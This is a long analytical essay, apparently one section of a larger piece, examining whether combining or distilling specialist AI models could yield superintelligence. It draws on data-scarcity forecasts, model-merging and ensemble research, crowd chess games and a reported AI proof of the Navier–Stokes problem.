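The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) counts the compute used to train merged or averaged weights towards this total. Merging two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would therefore produce a model over the threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though neither original exceeds it.

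For distillation, the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teachers. It does have to count the compute used to generate any training data that isn't public, including discarded answers, but this is usually far less. A student could therefore stay under the threshold even if it learned from ten teachers that were each over it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal summary, seems to say that the original model's compute does count when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, but the Commission's annex explicitly leaves it out of the cumulative total. The rules are therefore stricter about merging than about distillation, even though distillation preserved more of the specialists' skills in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

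## Is there enough data, and is it different enough?

The rebuttal's third premise is that training data is running out, so neither the separate models nor their combination can improve much. Developers will probably use up most of the good public text within a few years. They have several ways to keep improving their models after that, although the most powerful one works best where a computer can check the answers. The scenario also has a data problem that the rebuttal doesn't mention, which is that models trained on mostly the same text can learn little from each other.

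### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which gives five estimates of how much text developers might conceivably use. The lowest, about 96 trillion words, is the size of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The highest, 146,000 trillion words, is for human speech, if it were recorded. Combining the five gave about 740 trillion words.

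Most of that text is low-quality, so the researchers also estimated the stock of high-quality text. They added up the available digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these make up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set. That gave about 9 trillion words, which they expected developers to use up before 2026.

In 2024 they raised the estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the likely date to 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises the new version, gives two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections, which made the stock about five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times, which effectively made the stock another two to five times larger. The 300 trillion includes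 this repetition, so the distinct text comes to roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

The date depends on how fast compute grows. For a given training run,

tokens needed = √(20 × compute / 6)

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. A run of that size needs about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Their 80 per cent interval for when a run would need the whole stock was 2026 to 2032. The token estimate uses the usual six FLOP per weight per token and a rule of thumb that a model makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens per weight.

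The forecast still looks reasonable. Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would correspond to about 41 trillion tokens if it had all gone into pre-training. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the amount of text needed will grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year and reach 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028. Developers who train a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run will need that much sooner, by about a year if they use five times the usual number of tokens per weight.

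### What recent models trained on

Epoch AI also keeps a table of training-set sizes, which includes these models:

| Model | Released | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 16 |
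| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 |

Training sets more than doubled in size between Llama 3 and Qwen3, but the two models from that summer used much less text than Qwen3. Epoch's table ends in August 2025 and doesn't separate companies' own figures from estimates. Its figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is so far above the others that somebody probably estimated it from the model's compute. Since the leading developers keep the amount of training text secret for several of their largest models, outsiders can't tell how close the most advanced models were to the limit in 2026. Forethought thinks that shortages of good text are already reducing the gains from more pre-training.

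Progress could continue for a while after developers use up the text, because they could keep making models larger while training them on the same 300 trillion tokens. Epoch calculates from the Chinchilla formula that compute could increase up to about a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would take nearly three years.

### Using the same text again

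In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, and that further repeats help less and less.

Too many passes over the same text can also make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 2,000 novels. With repeated passes, a model's loss on other text fell at first and then rose, because the model was memorising the training text.

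Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, discourages memorising. With up to 32 times the usual weight decay, models with 150 million and 300 million weights did best after 16 passes through the text, while models with 600 million and 1.4 billion did best after eight. So the number of useful passes depends on the model's size and how it is trained. With these settings, the largest model did as well as the usual method would have done with twice as much text.

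A developer can also change the training task. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so it gets the same problems on every pass through the text. Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random. The hidden tokens change with each pass, so the model gets new problems from the same text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes these models as one response to the data shortage.

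### Text written by models

Language models can produce any amount of new text. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained on other models' writing can gradually lose the rarer parts of what people wrote, a problem called model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand. A model learns from 1,000 sentences chosen at random, then writes 1,000 sentences with the same frequencies for the next model to learn from, and so on. The chance that the fact is missing from the first 1,000 sentences is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Once it is missing, no later model can recover it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten. A fact that appears in one sentence in ten would almost certainly survive.

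Collapse in this example depends on each round's text replacing the last. If the developer keeps the original sentences, any fact they contain stays available. Kim and colleagues generated text with a 300-million-weight model, then trained a new model of the same size on both the real and generated text. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the model that generated the text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also treats basing generated text on real sources as essential. Alibaba has reported that earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's training set, so developers already use generated text on a large scale.

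But rewriting a document can't add a fact that was in neither the document nor the model rewriting it. Generated text helps a model learn more from its sources, so it mainly makes up for having too little data overall. It helps much less with subjects that nobody has written about.

### Other media and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were roughly 8 to 23 trillion images online in 2022. At 30 tokens per image, the figure Epoch uses, that is 240 to 690 trillion tokens, about as much as the effective stock of text. They concluded that images and video wouldn't prevent a shortage. Scientific instruments produce far more data, such as DNA sequences, but it isn't clear how much that data would improve a language model.

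Private text is more plentiful. By their estimate, social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the public web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets are growing fast. Privacy law and competition between the owners would also keep any one developer from using it all.

Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

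### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can produce useful training data without a person writing the answers. To teach a model to repair software, for example, a developer gives it a faulty program and a set of tests. The model tries many repairs, and training makes it more likely to produce repairs like the ones that passed the tests. Those repairs may be better than anything in the original training text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess through reinforcement learning by playing against itself, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that this took only four hours.

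The model has to succeed occasionally or it has nothing to learn from. If one attempt in 100 works, 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If one in 10,000 works, the chance is 0.6 per cent. Developers therefore need many problems that are hard for the model but not hopeless, and a reliable way to check the answers.

Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past the data shortage "relatively smoothly" by training on what models do in simulations and in the real world. That seems likely for mathematics and programming, but it is harder to build a test for whether a legal strategy was wise or a company chose the right product. Forethought says that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent, so developers may have to build separate exercises for many kinds of work.

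### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Forethought's September 2026 essay predicts that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but will not keep it from accelerating.

On the quantity of data, Forethought argues that better software, by definition, achieves the same ability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, so more experiments don't require more data.

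Quality is a bigger problem. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any person could. Coverage is also a problem. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. No such material would exist for a new design invented by AI, and adding a few AI-written papers to the training data wouldn't make up for that.

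Forethought expects both problems to make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends heavily on the percentage delay staying constant. If the delay doubled the length of the second step and quadrupled the third, all three would take 12 months and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought argues that every new design is equally undocumented at first, which is a plausible reason to expect a constant percentage delay, but nobody has measured the delay.

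In the essay, Forethought also concedes that some improvements work only when developers use more compute and data, and that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone. It classes this as a shortage of compute, but the label matters little for predicting whether the explosion will happen.

Transformer's article predates the essay but sets similar views from Forethought's Tom Davidson against those of several sceptics. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills that nobody has recorded, such as choosing promising experiments and running huge clusters. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

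Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement-learning exercises for AI developers, says a shortage of experts limits his work. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. The sceptics also see a circular problem with generated data, because a model must understand messy real-world work before it can simulate it, but needs data from that work to understand it.

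Davidson answers that the method of learning can transfer even when the skills don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the training method behind AlphaZero works for both. If AI researchers find a method that lets AI learn as efficiently as people do, they won't need millions of examples of each job. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job. The sceptics' best counterexample is self-driving cars. Developers have spent many years on them, even though a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

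The If Anyone Builds It website agrees with Forethought. It argues that people need much less data than AI does, so greater efficiency is possible, and that a shortage will slow developers only until they invent better methods. Qwen3's training set, for example, has about 8,000 times as many words as a person could read in a lifetime, though the comparison isn't quite fair because people also learn from sight, sound and practice. But like the website's point about electricity, this doesn't show how long inventing those methods will take.

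Both sides expect AI to get past the data shortage eventually and disagree mainly about how long that will take. Their agreement counts against the third premise as a permanent limit. In the combined-model scenario, the sceptics' point about coverage matters most, because each specialist model needs data from its own field.

### How much the models' data overlaps

Scarce data and overlapping data are different problems. Even if text were unlimited and each model could keep improving, combining the models would add few facts if every developer chose the same 36 trillion tokens.

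Developers appear to draw on similar sources. Most open web datasets start from Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues compared three well-known training sets and found that about half of each was scraped from the web, 15 to 20 per cent was books and 10 to 20 per cent was scientific papers. All three included Wikipedia. The comparison doesn't show how many individual documents the sets shared.

If two developers each picked 36 trillion tokens at random from a stock of 60 to 150 trillion, roughly 24 to 60 per cent of each one's text would also be in the other's. Real developers use similar filters to find the best pages, which should increase the overlap, while private and generated text reduces it. The overlap also grows as text becomes scarce, and once every developer uses all the good public text, their public training sets will be nearly identical.

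The Chinchilla formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose somebody merges ten Chinchilla-sized models without any loss. Each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, of which some proportion was common to all ten and the rest was unique:

| Shared text | Distinct tokens across ten models | Loss after a perfect merge | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 trillion | 1.859 | 100% |
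| 50% | 7.7 trillion | 1.875 | 80% |
| 90% | 2.7 trillion | 1.910 | 35% |
| 99% | 1.5 trillion | 1.933 | 5% |
| All | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0% |

Moderate overlap removes surprisingly little of the benefit, because ten models that share half their text still have more than five times as much distinct text as one. Overlap of 90 per cent or more removes most of the benefit. The formula measures how well a model predicts on average, so a rare but important fact that only one model had learned would barely change the result.

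Frontier models may differ more in their later training than in their pre-training. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, such as expert demonstrations and reinforcement-learning exercises, and each has records of how its own customers use its models. Much of this data is private. Even so, models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Different models from the same text

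The table assumes that two models trained on the same text learn the same things from it, which isn't quite true. Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They then averaged the models' predictions:

| System | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 300 million weights | 3.57 | Measured |
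| One model of unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| One 300-million-weight student of the eight models | 3.36 | Measured |
| Eight models with 300 million weights each | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

Even three models together beat the best result the researchers expected from a single model of any size. The student model kept 83 per cent of the improvement from using eight models, so most of the gain doesn't require running all eight every time.

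One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to rely on one of them, but models trained from different starting weights pick up different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of the clues.

The researchers estimate that their best method, with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, would match the ordinary method trained on 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, matched the ordinary method with 3.75 times as much. They also continued training a small Llama model on mathematics. Eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens, when combined, averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one version trained in the usual way on all 73 billion.

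This changes the comparison between ten Chinchillas and one larger run. With plenty of new text, a perfect merge can't beat the best single run on the same compute. When text is scarce but compute is plentiful, training several models and combining them can be the better choice. However, eight models that each make 16 passes over the text need 128 times as much compute as one model of the same size making one pass.

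The experiments were also tiny. The largest training set for models built from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, about a 22,000th of Qwen3's. The researchers' scaling curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more text, but nobody has tested this near the scale of frontier models. If the advantage did persist, a 5.17-fold reduction in the text needed would offset about two years of growth in demand. That would be very useful to developers, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden leap.

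### Data that owners won't share

Private data offers a better chance of combining models that really know different things. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, developed a way for organisations to contribute what a model learns from their data without handing over the data:

1. Everyone starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and has trained on a trillion tokens of web text.
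2. Each owner copies the feedforward layers, which make up most of the model's weights, and trains only the copy on its own data. The original stays frozen beside it.
3. The owner sends back the trained copy, called an expert.
4. The combined model keeps all the experts. At each layer, a small component called a router picks the four most relevant experts for each token.

Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens. These are some of the scores:

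| Test | Public model | Best expert | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

The average rose by 24 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 41 per cent doesn't match the averages in its tables. The combined model kept most of the experts' skill in mathematics and code, and it beat the best expert on MMLU by about four points. This is good evidence that models trained on different material can add to each other's abilities.

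Keeping the data separate lowers performance. In a smaller test with four experts, including the public one, the combined model averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, with twice the compute, averaged 51.5. The method also depends on the shared public model, so it doesn't offer a way to combine models that separate companies have built from scratch. When the experts trained without the frozen public model beside them, the average fell from 46.7 to 38.8 (both figures leave out an optional extra stage of router training).

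Some of the "private" data was a stand-in for real private data. The news and creative writing, for instance, came from a public web dataset. Sharing an expert can also leak some of its training text. Shi and colleagues tried to extract mathematics documents from the combined model and recovered 0.7 per cent of them, compared with 0.1 per cent from a model that had not been trained on them.

The larger obstacle is commercial. A hospital or a bank could contribute an expert without revealing most of its records, but its competitors could still use the combined model. Forethought notes that companies now commonly refuse to let AI developers train on their data, and that developers promise not to do so. It suggests that a developer could buy the data for more than it is worth to the company, or train a model that only that company may use. The second deal seems easier to agree on. It would produce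 many models with knowledge that the others lack, as the scenario requires, but the contracts would prevent anyone from combining them.

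## Does combined knowledge make a superintelligence?

Suppose somebody overcame incompatible weights, private data and commercial rivalry, and built one system that knew everything the separate models had learned. That system would not necessarily be a superintelligence, though people who fear it and people who think nobody could build it both tend to assume it would be.

### The argument from breadth

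The reasoning behind the assumption seems to be this:

1. A system that combines many specialists has expert ability in every field they cover.
2. No person is an expert in more than a few fields.
3. The system therefore exceeds every person.
4. A system that exceeds every person is a superintelligence.

The trouble is that "exceeds" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

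| | Cardiology | Tax law | Programming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cardiologist | 95 | 10 | 10 | 115 |
| Best tax lawyer | 10 | 95 | 10 | 115 |
| Best programmer | 10 | 10 | 95 | 115 |
| Combined system | 95 | 95 | 95 | 285 |

The system's total is about two and a half times any one person's, so it exceeds every person in breadth. But it only ties with the best person in each field, and the usual definition of superintelligence would require scores well above 95. This invented scale has hardly any room for that, and some real fields may not either. The system also only ties with the three experts working together, so it doesn't meet Genewein and colleagues' standard of outperforming large organisations.

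Patel claims that a model with every job's skills would be "functionally" superintelligent, and his argument works if superintelligence means having all those skills. In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever accepted a different definition, a mind that can *learn* to do every job. Combining what models already know doesn't give a system that ability.

To reach the stricter definition, the argument needs another premise, that knowing many fields makes a system better within each of them.

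### How breadth could improve each field

There is decent evidence for that premise in the history of science. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two sets of published medical papers that hardly ever cited each other and had hardly any readers in common. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up, often have unusually viscous blood. Swanson put the two findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small trial in 1989 found that it did help patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease.

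A thousand fields form 499,500 pairs, and a person who has mastered two fields covers one pair. Experts can ask each other for help, but a specialist in circulation has to suspect that fish oil is relevant before looking for someone who studies it. A system with expert knowledge of both fields could notice the connection by itself.

Most of those pairs probably contain nothing useful, though, and any connection that is found still has to be tested. To test Swanson's suggestion, doctors had to expose patients to cold water and measure the results. A combined system might produce promising ideas much faster than laboratories could test them.

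A million copies of a combined system might outperform a large company without any new kind of thinking. But a developer could get the same advantage by copying one good general model.

### Diminishing returns from human knowledge

Merging models would pool mostly what people had already discovered. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), a paper mainly about whether AI has goals of its own, argues that language models improved so quickly because they absorbed the results of thousands of years of human observation and thought. Heylighen expects more training on the same material to add less and less, because the models have already absorbed most of it.

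This is a good objection to the idea that merging ten models trained on the same web pages would produce a leap in intelligence. It is weaker against Swanson's kind of discovery, which needs no new facts. Heylighen also concedes that neural networks with good data can find patterns people have missed, such as the molecular causes of different cancers. Getting that data takes experiments and instruments, and he thinks no AI could do this without people. The objection applies only partly to Patel's version of the scenario, because its copies would collect new experience from their jobs.

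Heylighen's other argument is that uncertainty limits what more computing can achieve. More computing helps a great deal with theorems, code and chess, but less with markets, politics and the weather, because the information needed for an accurate prediction often doesn't exist. Suppose that nobody could predict a certain kind of event correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, even with all the available evidence, and that the best human forecaster manages 68 per cent. A superintelligence could then beat the forecaster by at most two percentage points.

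If many fields are like this, no system, merged or not, will *greatly* exceed the best humans in virtually all of them. The ceiling is less reassuring about danger, since software security and weapons design are not obviously close to their ceilings. Heylighen also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who found in 2026 that AI agents did worse than people on open-ended research questions even with plenty of compute. That finding is about existing agents, so it doesn't show where the ceiling is.

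Heylighen expects intelligence to grow mainly through a collective "Global Brain", a network in which people and AI make up for each other's limitations.

### Problems that are hard to divide

Large scientific collaborations are the best human evidence for the scenario, because their members combine different skills and regularly achieve results far beyond any one of them. In 2015, teams from the two main experiments at CERN's particle collider published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. The paper had 5,154 authors, none of whom could have built the detectors, written the software and analysed the collisions alone.

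Work in pure mathematics can also be divided. About 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, in papers totaling well over 10,000 pages. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one part was incomplete until two mathematicians published the missing argument, more than 1,000 pages long, in 2004. Dividing the work made the proof possible, but it also made it hard for anyone to be sure the proof was complete.

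Other problems seem to need one person who understands the whole problem. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. The proof had a serious gap, which he repaired the next year with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. A hundred average mathematicians hired in 1986 would probably not have found the proof in a month.

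Longer chains of reasoning are also more likely to contain an error. If an argument has 500 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it gets the whole argument right about 0.7 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. A slightly better reasoner can therefore do much better on a long problem. A group of models can make up the difference by checking every step and redoing the wrong ones, but only if its members recognise the errors, and models often make the same mistakes.

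This objection applies mainly to teams. A merged or distilled model has its knowledge in one set of weights and can follow a long argument without passing it to another model. Wiles's proof supports the case for breadth, since it depended on a connection between two areas of mathematics, elliptic curves and modular forms. But combining knowledge doesn't obviously provide the improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

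### Kasparov against the World

Chess is a good test of whether many average minds add up to an exceptional one, because everyone is working in the same field, so breadth can't help much. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the strongest player in history, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the World Team's moves, with a day for each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

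The physicist Michael Nielsen nevertheless considers the game a triumph for the crowd. He argues in *Kasparov versus the World* that the team played better than any of its members could have, and gives much of the credit to its organisation. An earlier crowd had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov. This time Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser to the team, gathered the best ideas from the public forum and from strong players into a shared tree of possible moves and replies. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

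Voting alone removes many bad moves, because careless voters tend to split their votes among different ones. But someone still has to find the good moves. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how Krush found the team's most admired move, on turn 10, while looking at positions on a pocket chess set. On turn 16, she took the winning suggestion more seriously after an email from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, while the game was going on. The crowd also contributed. On turn 19, for example, people on the forum found a flaw in the analysis by Khalifman's group of Russian grandmasters, and the team played a different move.

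A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov only about 150 rating points above Khalifman. By the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(150/400))

or about 0.30, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. So Khalifman alone could have expected to take some points from Kasparov. The commenter also pointed out that slow games help the weaker side, which can look up openings and try out moves on a board. The team may well have played better than Khalifman would have on his own, but one lost game can't show that, and it certainly doesn't show 50,000 ordinary players adding up to a champion.

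Later games have had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Magnus Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. In 2025 Carlsen, then the world's top-ranked player, drew with a crowd of 143,000. The game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025), and the crowd had five coaches, including a grandmaster.

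It also nearly lost early. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on the fifth move 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. Voting nearly failed because so many voters made the same careless mistake. Groups of AI models have the same weakness when their errors are correlated.

In the earlier chess experiment, a model that learned from beginners outplayed all of them, so combining average minds can produce a better one. But the model only reached the level of a modest club player. Both kinds of evidence suggest that pooling knowledge within one field mostly removes mistakes and helps a group find its members' best ideas.

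### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step.

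At first sight, the Navier–Stokes proof looks like the work of a collective superintelligence. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 100 agents first spent 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the result into Lean.

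That comes to 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second. One agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to produce what all of them wrote together. Using many agents therefore saved a lot of time, if most of that work was necessary. The agents also seem to have worked alone for long stretches, since they wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

But according to Quanta Magazine, the agents ran on a single advanced model that OpenAI hadn't released. They were copies with the same training, so the proof doesn't show different models pooling different knowledge. It was most likely due to both the model's ability and the number of copies, though either alone might explain it.

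OpenAI could find out how much communication and the new model's extra ability each contributed by giving the same number of tokens to 10,000 copies of the new model that can't communicate and 10,000 copies of an older model that can. If the isolated copies also found a proof, communication mattered little. If the older model's copies found one, the new model's extra ability wasn't essential. No such comparison seems to be public, and outsiders can't run one without the model. When Patel asked Sutskever what a million copies of him would achieve, Sutskever guessed that the returns would diminish because research needs people who think differently.

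The proof shows that AI can go beyond what people already know, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer. That counts against the strongest form of the diminishing-returns objection. It is harder to judge how far beyond existing knowledge AI can go. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Human researchers were also getting closer to a proof, and had expected this to be the next of the famous prize problems to be solved.

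### How to test for new ability

Some critics would not be impressed even by several such proofs. Newport claims in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence would take many more technical innovations, if it is possible at all, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. One reader replied that models had gone from almost nothing to a near-perfect score on a hard reasoning test within the year. Another answered that such tests measure knowledge more than intelligence. To settle this argument for combined models, somebody would have to look at which problems the combination solves that the individual models can't.

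One possible test is to give each ingredient model 1,000 attempts at each of a set of hard problems, then give the combined model the problems that no ingredient ever solved. The repeated attempts matter because a model that solves a problem once in 200 tries already has the ability, just unreliably, and combining may only have made it more consistent. The test can't prove that an ingredient would never succeed, because a model with a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt still has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

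Even a combined model that passed might only have breadth. For example, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English, then tested the result on 250 mathematics problems written in Japanese. The best of the original models solved 30 per cent of them and the merged model solved 52 per cent, including some that all the original models had missed. The original models didn't get 1,000 attempts each, so it isn't clear how many of those problems they could not have solved. The merged model needed only two skills, reading Japanese and doing arithmetic, which the original models already had between them.

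The problems should therefore fall within one ingredient model's field, to separate quality from breadth. If a chemistry specialist fails a purely chemical problem 1,000 times and the merged model solves it, knowledge of Japanese or tax law probably doesn't explain the success. The researchers would also need to compare the merged model with one model trained on all the same material, because the extra training data alone might explain it.

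Researchers have run the repeated-attempts test on single models before and after reinforcement learning, with conflicting results. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with many attempts. In those cases, training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Distillation did let a student model solve problems it couldn't solve before, though its teacher could already solve them. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some tasks the original failed on every attempt.

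No published test seems to apply this method to a combination of specialists within a single field. The nearest evidence comes from Xiaomi's distilled model, which beat some of its teachers on their own tests, but only slightly.
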